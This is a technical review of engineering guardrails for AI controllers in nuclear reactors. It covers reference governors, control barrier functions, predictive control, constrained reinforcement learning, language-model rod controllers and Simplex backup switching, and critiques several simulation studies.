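At Argonne National Laboratory, Dave, Lee and colleagues applied this method to a simulated reactor that produces 320 megawatts of heat (*Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, 2022). Its fuel is in pebbles, and molten fluoride salt carries the heat to a second salt loop. Three ordinary controllers held the reactor power and the temperatures of the salt entering and leaving the core, but nothing directly controlled the temperatures in the second loop. When power fell by 40 percent of full power,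 the temperature at the heat exchanger's secondary inlet dropped by about 2.2°C and that at the outlet rose by about 6°C.

The team gave the governor limits on both temperatures and limited power changes to 5 percent of full power per minute. The temperature limits represented the kind a plant owner might set to reduce corrosion and wear, not limits for preventing fuel damage.

The governor made its forecasts using a linear model with 13 variables, fitted to data from simulated manoeuvres. Three of the variables were concentrations of the fission products that release delayed neutrons. No instrument measures these concentrations, so a separate program estimated them from the reactor power. The governor's commands went to a more detailed simulation, so the test included some difference between the governor's model and the "plant".

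The request was to cut power from 100 to 60 percent at 5 percent a minute. At about 347 seconds the governor stopped the reduction, although the inlet temperature was still above its minimum of 428.23°C. The temperature kept falling for some time, then settled close to the minimum. At 700 seconds the team lowered the minimum by 0.25°C, and the governor immediately let power fall further, then intervened again. Changing limits during a manoeuvre would be useful if, for example, a diagnostic program found that a pump had deteriorated.

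Sensor noise made the governor much more restrictive. The team added random errors to the temperature readings, with three standard deviations equal to 0.5°C, and the governor had to keep the temperature that far above its limit. This margin was twice the 0.25°C relaxation and nearly a quarter of the temperature change that the power cut would have caused. The admissible region shrank sharply and its boundary became erratic. Filtering the readings helped, but some noise remained.

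Dave and colleagues designed the governor to keep the plant in a preferred region well inside the trip setpoints, not to replace the protection system. An operator could bypass it and control the plant manually. The researchers noted that their fixed model would become less accurate over weeks or months as fuel burned and deposits built up in the heat exchangers.

When an AI controller requests several changes at once, a single κ lets one unacceptable request hold back all the others. Dave, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm*, used a variant called a command governor, which looks for the admissible combination of setpoints closest to the requested one. On a simulated molten-salt loop, it adjusted a flow rate and a temperature separately while enforcing two temperature limits. It also worked when the team raised or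 lowered one limit by 2°C over 800 seconds. Tightening the limit was harder, because a wrong setpoint could break it immediately. The simulation had no sensor noise or nuclear reactions, so it is weaker evidence than the reactor study.

### A governor behind a reinforcement-learning planner

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory, added an AI controller to make the requests, which neither Argonne study had. It used a similar salt-cooled design that produces 280 megawatts of heat at full power. The planner was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Once a month it decided whether the pumps needed maintenance and set hourly power targets for the month ahead. A governor then checked the targets against minimum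 flows in the two salt loops and a maximum temperature of 890 K at the heat exchanger's secondary outlet. A separate limit kept the control rods from moving faster than 0.3075 millimetres a second, equivalent to a power change of about 5 percent of full power a minute.

In one load-following test, the planned power would have taken the outlet temperature over its maximum. The governor changed the target and forecast that the temperature would stay within the limit, but it still went over in the detailed simulation that stood in for the plant. The governor's model had slightly underestimated the temperature's response while power was changing.

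The model did reasonably well by the usual measure, with an average error in core power of under 1 percent over a simulated year. But its largest errors came during power changes, when a governor has to be accurate. Lim and colleagues concluded that the model was unsuitable for operating especially close to constraints. A plant owner should therefore judge a governor's model by its largest errors near the limits rather than its average error.

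The planner and the governor also shared a weakness, because the planner learned from data produced by the same model the governor used for its forecasts. If that model was too optimistic about a manoeuvre, the planner could propose it and the governor could approve it. Giving the governor a separately developed model would reduce this risk.

A second test simulated a steam generator fault that made the returning salt hotter. The original model could not have detected the fault because its only measurement was core power, which the ordinary controllers were holding on target. The team had to add a measurement of flow in the second loop and retrain the model on data that included such faults. The temperature still exceeded its limit when the fault occurred, around hour 12.5, because the governor could not anticipate it. The governor reduced the power target at hour 13, but further violations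 followed. The retrained model underestimated the temperature in the new conditions, and the team had not recalculated the admissible region.

Lim and colleagues suggest moving the governor's limits inward by a buffer that covers the expected errors. This buffer would probably have prevented the small violation during load following. It is a less convincing answer to the steam generator fault, which changed the plant between two hourly decisions. Checking commands cannot prevent damage that has another cause, so the plant still needs automatic responses to disturbances.

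### When the plant model changes during operation

An ageing model can be updated continuously from plant data, but the governor can then no longer guarantee that leaving the command unchanged is safe.

Suppose the governor in the earlier example has accepted 70 percent power. New data then show that each percentage point of power reduction lowers the temperature by 0.06°C rather than 0.05°C. At 70 percent, the temperature would now end up 1.8°C below its full-power value, which exceeds the 1.5°C limit. The lowest safe power is now 75 percent, but the AI controller still requests 66 percent. The classical formula can only produce setpoints between 70 and 66 percent, all of which break the limit, so the governor cannot raise the setpoint to 75 percent.

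Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, describe this problem and drop κ. Their governor searches the whole permitted range of setpoints for the admissible one closest to the request, so it can move back past the last accepted value. If no setpoint is admissible, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared predicted violations over the forecast, with a slight preference for setpoints near the request.

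Oveissi and Goel tested this in simulation on a simple linear system, an oscillator and a fluid-flow equation, none of them a reactor. In the oscillator and fluid-flow tests, the constrained variable stayed within its limit even during a period when no setpoint was admissible, but they do not guarantee that it always will. For a nuclear plant, the larger difficulty is that the guardrail's model now changes during operation. Readings from a faulty sensor could gradually alter the model until the guardrail accepts an unsafe setpoint. It would be more prudent to collect data continuously but install each new model only after testing it, and to keep the wider search so that the governor can move the setpoint back when a new model is less favourable than the old one.

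### Control barrier functions

A reference governor adjusts setpoints, so it cannot check an AI controller that moves the rods or pumps itself. A control barrier function can. It is a formula h(x) that turns the state of the plant, x, into a single number measuring how much safety margin is left. The safe set consists of all states in which h(x) is zero or more. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet:

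dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the proposed command. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all at the boundary. If the AI controller's command u_AI fails, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes. This is the passing command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖².

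For example, let h be the number of degrees left before a temperature limit, and let α(h) be 0.5h per minute. The temperature may then rise by at most 2°C a minute with 4°C left, and by at most 0.5°C a minute with 1°C left. Suppose the temperature would be steady without rod movement, and each rod step per minute adds 0.5°C a minute to its rate of rise. If the AI controller commands 6 steps a minute with 4°C left, the filter allows 4.

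The condition also helps after the system passes a limit. When h is negative, α(h) is too, so the filter permits only commands that increase h. Ames and colleagues note that noise or modelling errors may push a real system out of the safe set, and that the filter then drives it back.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a discrete-time version in which a number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining margin a command may use in one step. When s is 0.2, a command may use a fifth of the margin, and when s is 1, it may use all of it, so the filter doesn't intervene until a command would cross the limit in the next step. A reactor with slow actuators needs a low s, although this also restricts the controller somewhat when the plant is far from the limit.

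Finding a suitable h is the hard part, as *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) acknowledges. The distance to a limit is often not enough, just as the car's distance from the wall does not show whether it can stop. A filter that always enforces its limit can also disrupt the control it supervises. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how such filters can create unwanted resting points and endless cycles. A reactor could then stay within its limits while its power settled at the wrong level or its rods moved back and forth indefinitely.

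Park, in *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, simulated a small pressurised water reactor producing 160 megawatts of heat. An ordinary controller moved the rods, a controller trained by reinforcement learning managed the feedwater and turbine side, and a barrier filter checked their combined command. The filter's limits were a DNB ratio of at least 1.3, a cladding temperature of at most 344°C, and a power change of at most 5 percent a minute. It changed the command in fewer than 2 percent of time steps during steady operation and about 15 percent during rapid changes, and each calculation took less than a millisecond.

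To test robustness, Park changed four properties of the simulated plant by 5 to 15 percent without changing the controllers to match. The DNB ratio never fell below 2.153, and the paper reports no safety violations. The paper overstates the result when it calls the filter a mathematical guarantee. The filter obtained the rate of change of h from a neural network trained to imitate the plant, so the guarantee applies to the network's version of the plant, not the plant itself.

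Another problem is that Park defined h as the smallest of three margins with different units and very different sizes: the DNB ratio minus 1.3, 344 minus the cladding temperature, and 0.05 minus the rate of power change. The power-rate margin can never exceed 0.05, and the DNB margin stayed above 0.85 throughout the tests, so the DNB margin never determined h. The tests therefore show little about whether the filter can protect the fuel from DNB. In the test with sudden 20 percent changes in demand, the combined controller's largest tracking error was 40.4 percent, against 16.2 percent for an ordinary controller. Park attributes this to an aggressive response that the filter allowed by design. Such a large error is hard to reconcile with a limit of 5 percent a minute on power changes, and the paper supports its claim of no violations only with DNB ratios.

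Treating each limit as a separate condition would avoid having to combine quantities measured in different units. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats limits this way.

### Model predictive control

At each step, a model predictive controller uses a plant model to find the best sequence of future commands that keeps the predicted plant state within limits. It carries out the first command, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. It can plan around a limit well in advance, for instance by starting a power change early so that xenon does not force a large rod movement later.

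As a guardrail, predictive control can either move the control rods itself while the AI only chooses targets, or filter the AI's commands by searching for a safe sequence of commands whose first step is as close as possible to the AI's. Dave and colleagues preferred a governor because its main purpose is to enforce constraints and because it leaves the ordinary controllers separate. In classic predictive control, one algorithm handles both the high-level targets and the actuators, so operators cannot bypass part of it as easily.

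| Device | What it changes | What it relies on | Typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip or rate limit | Any single command | A fixed bound | Permitted commands add up to an unsafe state |
| Reference governor | A setpoint | A forecast with the setpoint held constant | The forecast is too optimistic |
| Barrier filter | A command to an actuator | The present margin and its rate of change | The margin formula ignores what the actuators can do |
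| Predictive control | A whole sequence of commands | A forecast and a definition of the best result | The calculation finishes late or finds no solution |

Recent reactor work has concentrated on making the predictive control calculation faster. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) tests its method on a full-scale pressurised water reactor following demand, with the speed of the control rods as the command. It also describes OAPS, a system that gives control-room operators real-time recommendations from a set of optimal strategies. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), the command is the amount of boron or pure water that a human operator adds to the coolant, and the controller knows the turbine's power schedule 30 minutes ahead. The method speeds up the calculation with behaviour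 cloning, which trains a program to imitate another controller's decisions. The resulting program is itself an AI controller, and its commands need a separate check because it can make mistakes that the original controller's limits would have ruled out.

*GURU* (2026) includes a prototype for a 100-kilowatt microreactor that uses a simplified physics model instead of a learned one. Rotating drums around the core control the reactor's power, and the model forecasts the effect of each drum angle. A graphics processor evaluates thousands of possible futures in parallel, fast enough for a user to steer the simulated reactor live. A physics model can still be wrong, but engineers can trace its errors to particular assumptions more easily than a neural network's.

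### Where command checks break down

**Model error** affects every device that forecasts. In a fusion simulation in *MPC strategies for density profile control with pellet fueling* (2025), a predictive controller fired fuel pellets into a plasma while trying to keep the density at the plasma's edge below a limit. At one moment when a controller using a single forecast fired a pellet, the density exceeded the limit in three-quarters of the scenarios that allowed for uncertainty. Checking many scenarios is safer but takes longer. The version that did so took 65 milliseconds on average, against a limit of 100, and according to the paper it could run in real time with better hardware or a specialised solver.

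Delays in sensors, filtering, calculation or actuators can make a correct command arrive too late. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) used barrier filters to keep a simulated power grid's frequency within limits. The ideal filter needed one central calculation with a full model, so they replaced it with local filters that used only local measurements and took time to respond. They then calculated how far response time, load changes and measurement errors could move the grid from its ideal behaviour, and how far the frequency might go outside its limits. A reactor filter needs the same calculation, and engineers should add the result to its margin.

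**Saturated actuators** are already moving as far or as fast as they can. The basic barrier filter of Ames and colleagues assumes that the actuators can make any correction. If it commands rod insertion at 10 steps a minute and a downstream rate limit allows 5, the plant gets only half the correction. Rate limits should therefore restrict movements that raise power more tightly than those that lower it, and the filter must account for both limits. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* explains that a barrier function designed around the actuator limits ensures that the filter can always find a permissible command, at least while the model holds and the plant is in the safe set.

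Bernard, Henry and Lanning (1988) limited reactivity to the amount that the controller could offset in time by reversing the direction of its control mechanism. Delayed neutrons can keep power rising after a rod stops moving, so the controller has to begin slowing the rise before power reaches its target. The researchers derived the rule mathematically and tested the resulting digital controller in experiments. The rule would suit an AI controller well because it depends on reactor physics and rod speed, not on how the controller chose its command.

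Sometimes **no command satisfies every limit**, because a fault has already taken the plant too far or because two limits conflict. If the limit only reduces wear, it is reasonable for the guardrail to choose the command with the smallest predicted violation, as Oveissi and Goel do. The guardrail should instead hand over to a backup controller or shut the reactor down if the limit protects the fuel. Engineers must also decide in advance which limits take priority. The Argonne governor stopped a power reduction to keep a heat exchanger warm, which was right for routine load following but would be dangerous if operators needed to lower the power for safety. A guardrail that protects equipment must therefore never be able to block or delay a power reduction ordered by the operators, the limitation system or the protection system.

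## Training the controller to respect limits

A command check corrects bad commands after the AI controller has issued them. Engineers can also train the controller to issue fewer of them, usually through reinforcement learning. The controller practises on a simulator, where at each step it receives measurements, issues a command and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the simulated plant behaves as the engineers want. The training program adjusts the controller to make commands that led to more total reward more likely. This produces a policy, a rule that turns measurements into commands.

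If the reward measures only how closely power matches demand, the controller will learn to break a temperature limit whenever that improves the match. Engineers therefore have to build the limit into the training.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step the plant spends outside a limit. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of:

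E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − w·cₜ)]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is 1 if the plant is outside the limit and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many simulated runs, w is the penalty weight, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for a chemical reactor, where the controller loses 1,000 points for thermal runaway.

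The weight determines how much performance the controller gives up to stay within limits. Suppose the controller loses 0.2 points a step by staying within a temperature limit, because it has to supply less power than the grid demands. It then scores higher by breaking the limit if the weight is 0.1, but by respecting it if the weight is 0.4. Engineers rarely know the size of this loss in advance, and it changes with demand. If they choose an enormous weight to be safe, the controller may learn to stay so far from the limit that it hardly follows demand.

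### Learning the penalty weight

Engineers can instead set a budget for violations, d, and let the training program find the weight:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates the same comfort limit for a heated building both as a constraint and as a cost. The constraint's budget is easier to choose than the cost's weight, because the budget refers to something engineers can count.

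To solve the constrained problem, the training program turns it back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ (lambda), called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ(E[Σ γᵗcₜ] − d)

The program changes the policy to increase L, and changes λ according to how far violations are over or under the budget. In its simplest form, the update adds η(V − d) to λ, where V is the discounted number of violations, d is the budget and η is a small learning rate. If V is 100 over the budget and η is 0.001, λ rises by 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

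Training adjusts λ, the penalty for breaking the limit, more slowly than the policy, so that the controller has time to adapt to each penalty before it changes. If λ reacts too slowly, the controller keeps breaking the limit while the penalty rises, and the penalty may end up too high. The controller then becomes overcautious, the penalty falls and the violations return. The textbook compares the basic update to integral control, which responds to accumulated past error. It also describes versions that respond to the present error and its rate of change as well, which reduces these swings.

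### The Argonne training study

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) applied learned weights to the salt-cooled reactor from the Argonne reference governor study. They set limits on the same two heat-exchanger temperatures and gave each limit its own weight. The AI controller chose the power setpoint, and its reward was the negative of the squared gap between the power demanded and supplied.

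Both weights started at zero, so the controller first learned to follow demand and ignored the limits. As the weights rose, the controller learned to stay within the limits. Sun and colleagues allowed the weights to rise but never to fall, which prevented swings between safe and unsafe behaviour. But a weight that rises too far early in training stays too high.

The team trained the controller on 21,600 simulated runs, using a simplified model fitted to data from Argonne's detailed simulator. They then tested it on 30 other runs of 2,250 steps each, alongside controllers they had trained with fixed weights.

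| Penalty weight | Share of time outside a limit | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | 3.4 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 36.98% | 832 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.23% | 208 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | 8.8 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | 7.4 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | 11.0 |

Setting the weight too low is clearly disastrous. The advantage of learned weights over a fixed weight of 0.4 is much smaller and could be partly chance, since the team reported one result per setting and no spread across repeated training runs. A more dependable benefit of learned weights is that nobody had to search for the right one. The type of neural network also mattered. A version with a memory of earlier steps, also trained with learned weights, was outside a limit 7.96 percent of the time because it responded more slowly when the limits changed.

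Sun and colleagues originally wanted to meet a stricter requirement, a high probability that a whole run contains no violation. That probability is hard to optimise directly, so they limited the expected number of violating steps instead. This substitution is valid because the chance of at least one violation in a run can't be greater than the expected number of violating steps. Keeping that number below 0.05, for example, would make at least 95 percent of runs free of violations. But the trained controller averaged 3.4 violating steps per run, which is too high to guarantee that any runs are free of violations. All 30 runs could have had three or four violating steps each, or one run could have had about 100 and the others none.

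### Failure on the detailed simulator

The detailed simulator takes days to compute one manoeuvre, and training a controller requires thousands of practice runs. The team therefore trained a new controller on a version of the simplified model with finer time steps, then connected it to the detailed simulator without further training. They also clipped its commands so that the power setpoint could change only slightly at each step.

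The controller followed demand well at first, but as the inlet temperature approached its minimum, the setpoint began to oscillate, which made other plant variables unstable.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the simplified model caused the problem. They had fitted it to smooth manoeuvres, so it probably missed how steeply reactor power responds to a sudden change in reactivity. Small back-and-forth corrections were harmless in the simplified model but not in the detailed one. The clip did not help enough, probably in part because the team had chosen its size using the simplified model. Lim and colleagues' governor had a related weakness, since its model was least accurate while power was changing.

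The problem arose near a limit, where the controller had to balance meeting demand against controlling temperature. A transfer test that covered only routine power changes, well inside the limits, would have missed it. Engineers should therefore drive a newly transferred controller toward each limit in the best simulator they have before using it in a plant.

### Compliance on average and enforced limits

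The multiplier λ is used only during training. Once the controller is running, nothing calculates a penalty or compares a command with the constraint limit used in training. The trained network only tends to avoid situations that were penalized in the simulator. A command check, by contrast, tests each command against the plant's current state.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, where constraints hold on average, from hard safety, where they hold at every step. According to the survey, process plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, but standard constrained learning mostly provides statistical safety after training.

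An average can be the right measure for some limits. The Argonne temperature limits were meant to reduce wear, which accumulates, so a few brief violations may matter little. But a single departure from nucleate boiling can damage fuel, and staying within limits at other times does not compensate for it.

The averaged constraint in Park's study of a small pressurised water reactor could be met even when some steps were unsafe. Park trained the controller with learned multipliers and required the discounted sum of 1.3 minus the DNB ratio to be zero or less. Each safe step adds a negative number to this sum, which can cancel the positive number from an unsafe step. Without discounting, 99 steps at a ratio of 2.5 add −118.8 and one step at a dangerous 1.0 adds only 0.3, so the run would easily satisfy the constraint. Sun and colleagues avoided this by counting each step as 1 if it violated a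 limit and 0 if it did not. Park relied on the barrier filter to enforce the limit at each step.

The Korean study is more useful on how to make training itself safer. Park first had the controller imitate an ordinary one, which cut the initial rate of violations from 45 to 3 percent. Park started with relaxed limits and tightened them over 20,000 practice runs, because training was unstable with zero tolerance from the start. Without the filter, the learned controller reduced accumulated tracking error by 39 percent in a test with sudden power steps and by 49 percent in a steady ramp, compared with an ordinary controller. But its largest error in the ramp was 10.7 percent, against 5.0 percent for the ordinary controller. The DNB ratio never fell below 2.43 under the learned controller, but it stayed above 2.57 under the ordinary one, so the tests do not show that constrained training protected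 the fuel.

Trainers can make a limit stricter by ending a simulated run as a failure, with a heavy penalty, as soon as the plant crosses it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this as a way to represent limits that must hold at every instant. Ending the run resembles a reactor trip and stops the controller from accepting a violation in exchange for later reward. But the penalty only discourages violations, and the controller can still make mistakes in states it has rarely practised.

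Sun and colleagues also built a smooth clip into the controller's output, but it limits only the power setpoint, not the temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) asks developers to report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. Developers who claim that a controller always respects a limit would then need to report the number and size of all violations, not just a percentage of time.

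### High compliance in familiar conditions

The clearest recent evidence on how well trained controllers stay within limits comes from behaviour cloning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, researchers at Université Paris-Saclay and the reactor builder Framatome trained neural networks to copy the predictive controller that adjusts boron in a simulated pressurised water reactor. The controller has to keep the axial offset within 5 percentage points of a reference value. Axial offset is the difference in power between the upper and lower halves of the core, as a share of total power.

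The researchers began with about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated 48-hour runs. They then let each network control the simulated reactor, recorded what the predictive controller would have done in the states the network reached, and added those answers to the training data. This step matters because a small mistake can take a network that imitates the predictive controller into states that the predictive controller itself never reaches. They trained each of four designs 20 times from different random starting points.

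The first test used 500 new runs of the same kind as the training data. The second used 175 runs in which the planned power change reversed direction at short notice, as it might if a grid operator changed an instruction. The predictive controller kept within the limit in all of these runs.

| Test | Runs within the limit, network alone | With a command check and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar demand | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% |
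| Sudden reversals | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% |

A controller that succeeded in about 19 of 20 familiar runs failed in at least three-quarters of the unfamiliar ones, although the reactor and the limit were the same. The probability of compliance depends on the mix of situations tested, which may differ from the mix in a plant.

The check simulated each proposed sequence of commands over the next 30 minutes. If any step broke the limit, the predictive controller took over for that decision. The check still missed some violations, because a sequence can be safe for 30 minutes but leave the reactor in a state with no safe continuation. When demand changed so aggressively that even the predictive controller broke the limit, the checked networks did about as badly. During these sudden reversals in demand, the unchecked networks' violations were 10 to 24 times as large as the predictive controller's.

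Accurate copying did not ensure compliance either. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) tested the same approach on 1,000 runs. The network that copied its teacher most closely stayed within the limit in 95.3 percent of runs, while a slightly less accurate one did so in 97.8 percent. Average error counts all decisions equally, but only the few made close to the limit determine whether the plant crosses it. Beja-Battais and colleagues also used each network only to give the predictive controller a starting guess. Three of the four designs then stayed within the limit in every run and the fourth in 99.6 percent, but calculation time fell by only about 15 percent.

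### Language models as reactor controllers

In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write rod commands as text. The model has 360 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and have since added tests and made its claims more cautious.

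The model takes a starting power and a target power and outputs six numbers that give the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. It first learned what valid rod commands look like, without any power values, and then learned which commands lead to which power. When the team skipped the first stage, almost every command failed. All the examples came from a simulator of a pressurised water reactor.

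Lee and colleagues tested each version of the model on 2,000 new power changes. With 1,000 training examples, 36.9 percent of runs ended within 5 percent of the target power. This rose to 83.9 percent with 10,000 examples and 97.4 percent with 100,000. The number of runs with errors above 10 percent fell from 771 to 89 and then to none. The versions trained on 10,000 and 100,000 examples did better than a simple rule with six separately tuned settings, which reached 75.8 percent. The team did not compare the model with a modern predictive controller.

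Lee and colleagues call these tests "closed-loop", but the model issued one command per run and received no measurements while the rods moved. The score depended only on the final power, so a command that sent power or temperature past a limit on the way to the right final value would have counted as a success. The training data also left out plant operating limits. The results therefore measure how accurately the model reaches a target and provide almost no evidence about whether it respects limits.

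With 100,000 examples, the model missed the target in 53 runs, and in 52 of those it moved both banks at the same time. It moved both banks together in only 75 runs overall. A guardrail that sent every such command to a simulator or an operator first would have caught most of the bad commands while delaying fewer than 4 percent of all commands.

This pattern may not hold under different conditions. The team trained another version on two starting arrangements of the rods. It came within 5 percent of the target in 99.6 percent of runs from the original arrangement, but in only 90.3 percent from the mirrored one, where its largest error was 21.2 percent. Half of the training examples had used the mirrored arrangement, so these runs did not test the controller in an unfamiliar situation.

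Lee and colleagues distinguish reliability in the conditions they sampled from safety in a real plant, where the system would also have to cope with faulty sensors, damaged equipment and unusual events. For now, they consider it most defensible for the system to suggest commands that people or automatic checks test in a simulator first. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds that models acting as direct controllers come with no guarantees, have uneven ability and mainly suit slow processes that can tolerate delay.

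Other designs for nuclear plants keep the final decision outside the learned model. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes a control-room adviser whose recommendations must pass safety gates, while operators keep authority over the plant. In *GURU*'s microreactor design, a learned layer proposes control-drum movements, and about 100 variations of a physics simulation rate each proposal before any command reaches the machinery.

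### What training adds to the outer guardrails

Training still matters when a separate system checks the controller's commands, because no check catches everything. Suppose a check misses 1 percent of unsafe commands, and each violating step in the Argonne tests came from one unsafe command. The check would then miss about eight unsafe commands per run from the controller with a fixed weight of 0.1, but only one in about 30 runs from the controller with learned weights. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since the mistakes that remain after training may come from situations that the check's model also gets wrong.

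Fewer interventions also leave the trained controller in charge of the plant. A governor that had to correct the 0.1 controller over a third of the time would in effect be running the reactor, though engineers designed it to enforce limits, not to follow demand well.

Better training does not always reduce interventions, though. In the Paris-Saclay and Framatome tests, the check rejected about 1.6 percent of each network's decisions on familiar demand, even though some networks broke the limit more than twice as often as others without the check. The researchers suggest that a few inherently difficult situations caused most of the rejections. The better networks were still worth using because they controlled the axial offset more closely the rest of the time.

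Designers may also use the check to justify a more aggressive controller. Park made the rod controller in the combined system respond 2.5 times as strongly as the ordinary one, reasoning that the barrier filter would contain any overshoot. In the test with sudden power steps, the combined system had the lowest DNB ratio of the three controllers. If the filter failed, the plant would have a more aggressive controller than before. A safer approach is to train the controller to stay within the limits without the filter, test it that way in simulation, and then add the filter without loosening anything else.

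## Handing over to a backup controller or shutting the reactor down

If the AI controller keeps proposing bad commands despite its training and the command checks, or if a fault leaves no good commands available, another system has to take over. The first fallback is a simpler controller that keeps the reactor operating, and the last is the protection system, which shuts the reactor down.

### The Simplex architecture

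The usual design for handing over to a simpler controller is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has four parts. The AI controller runs the plant in normal conditions. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified, and it calculates its own command continuously so that it can take over at once. A monitor uses the plant's state to check whether the backup could still recover the plant if it took over. A switch selects which controller's commands reach the rods and pumps.

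Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It was later used with learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The AI may be the more capable controller, but it keeps its authority only while the conditions for safe operation hold. The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. The paper also combines Simplex with command filters, so that a filter corrects isolated bad commands and Simplex switches to the backup when the problem is more serious.

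In an existing plant, the obvious backup is the ordinary controller that the AI replaced. It has years of operating history, but only from states it reached itself. An AI controller might hand over the plant with the rods in an unusual position or xenon building up after a power change, so engineers would need to verify that the old controller works from those states too.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

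The monitor has to act before the plant reaches a limit, because the handover takes time and the backup can't reverse a trend immediately. If power is rising at a rate r, the handover takes d seconds, and the backup can slow the rise by a every second, power will climb by a further:

r × d + r²/(2a)

The first term is the rise during the delay. The second is the braking-distance formula, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use in *Neural Simplex Architecture* for a rover that must stop before it hits an obstacle.

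In this example, the limit is the 106 percent rod stop from the earlier illustration. The AI controller can raise power by at most 0.5 percentage points per second, the handover takes 2 seconds, and the backup can then reduce the rate of rise by 0.05 points per second each second. Power could climb another 0.5 × 2 + 0.5²/(2 × 0.05) = 3.5 points before it stops rising, so the monitor must start the handover at 102.5 percent. If it waited until 106 percent, power could peak at 109.5 percent.

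Halving the AI's maximum rate to 0.25 points a second cuts the margin to about 1.1 points, so the AI could keep control up to 104.9 percent. A stricter rate limit can therefore give the AI a wider operating range. The monitor can't use a smaller margin just because it measures a low present rate, unless something stops the AI from speeding up during the two-second delay.

A real reactor has too many interacting variables for one formula, so the monitor needs a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that works in three steps:

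1. The monitor predicts the state that the AI's proposed command would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup taking over from that state and running until the plant reaches a condition already known to be safe, such as steady operation at reduced power.
3. If the plant stays within its limits throughout, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

The takeover is safe because the monitor approved the previous command only after showing that the backup controller could recover from the state that command led to. A longer simulation covers more of the recovery but is more sensitive to sensor noise and errors in the plant model.

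### What happened on a real robot

A recent experiment showed that the guarantee depends on the model. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They verified two backup controllers and then injected faults that made the main controller steer the wrong way.

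At each step, the monitor predicted where the robot would be a short time later and checked whether a backup could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the verification, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres.

With the same setting, the physical robot strayed as far as 11.44 metres. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead worked with either backup alone, but when the system could switch between the two, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers. Only the longest setting, 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every arrangement. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available, so calculation time was not the problem.

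Jäger and colleagues found the right setting by trial and error. A reactor owner can't do the same, because it would mean exceeding real limits. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that a threshold calibrated in tests is evidence rather than a formal guarantee. The robot's verified model also had only two variables, its distance from the path and its heading. Verifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and the team left systems with more variables for future work.

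Switching too early can also cause problems. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers asked test pilots to dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then counted a takeover as justified if less than 1.5 seconds were left to avoid a crash. One pilot thought a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

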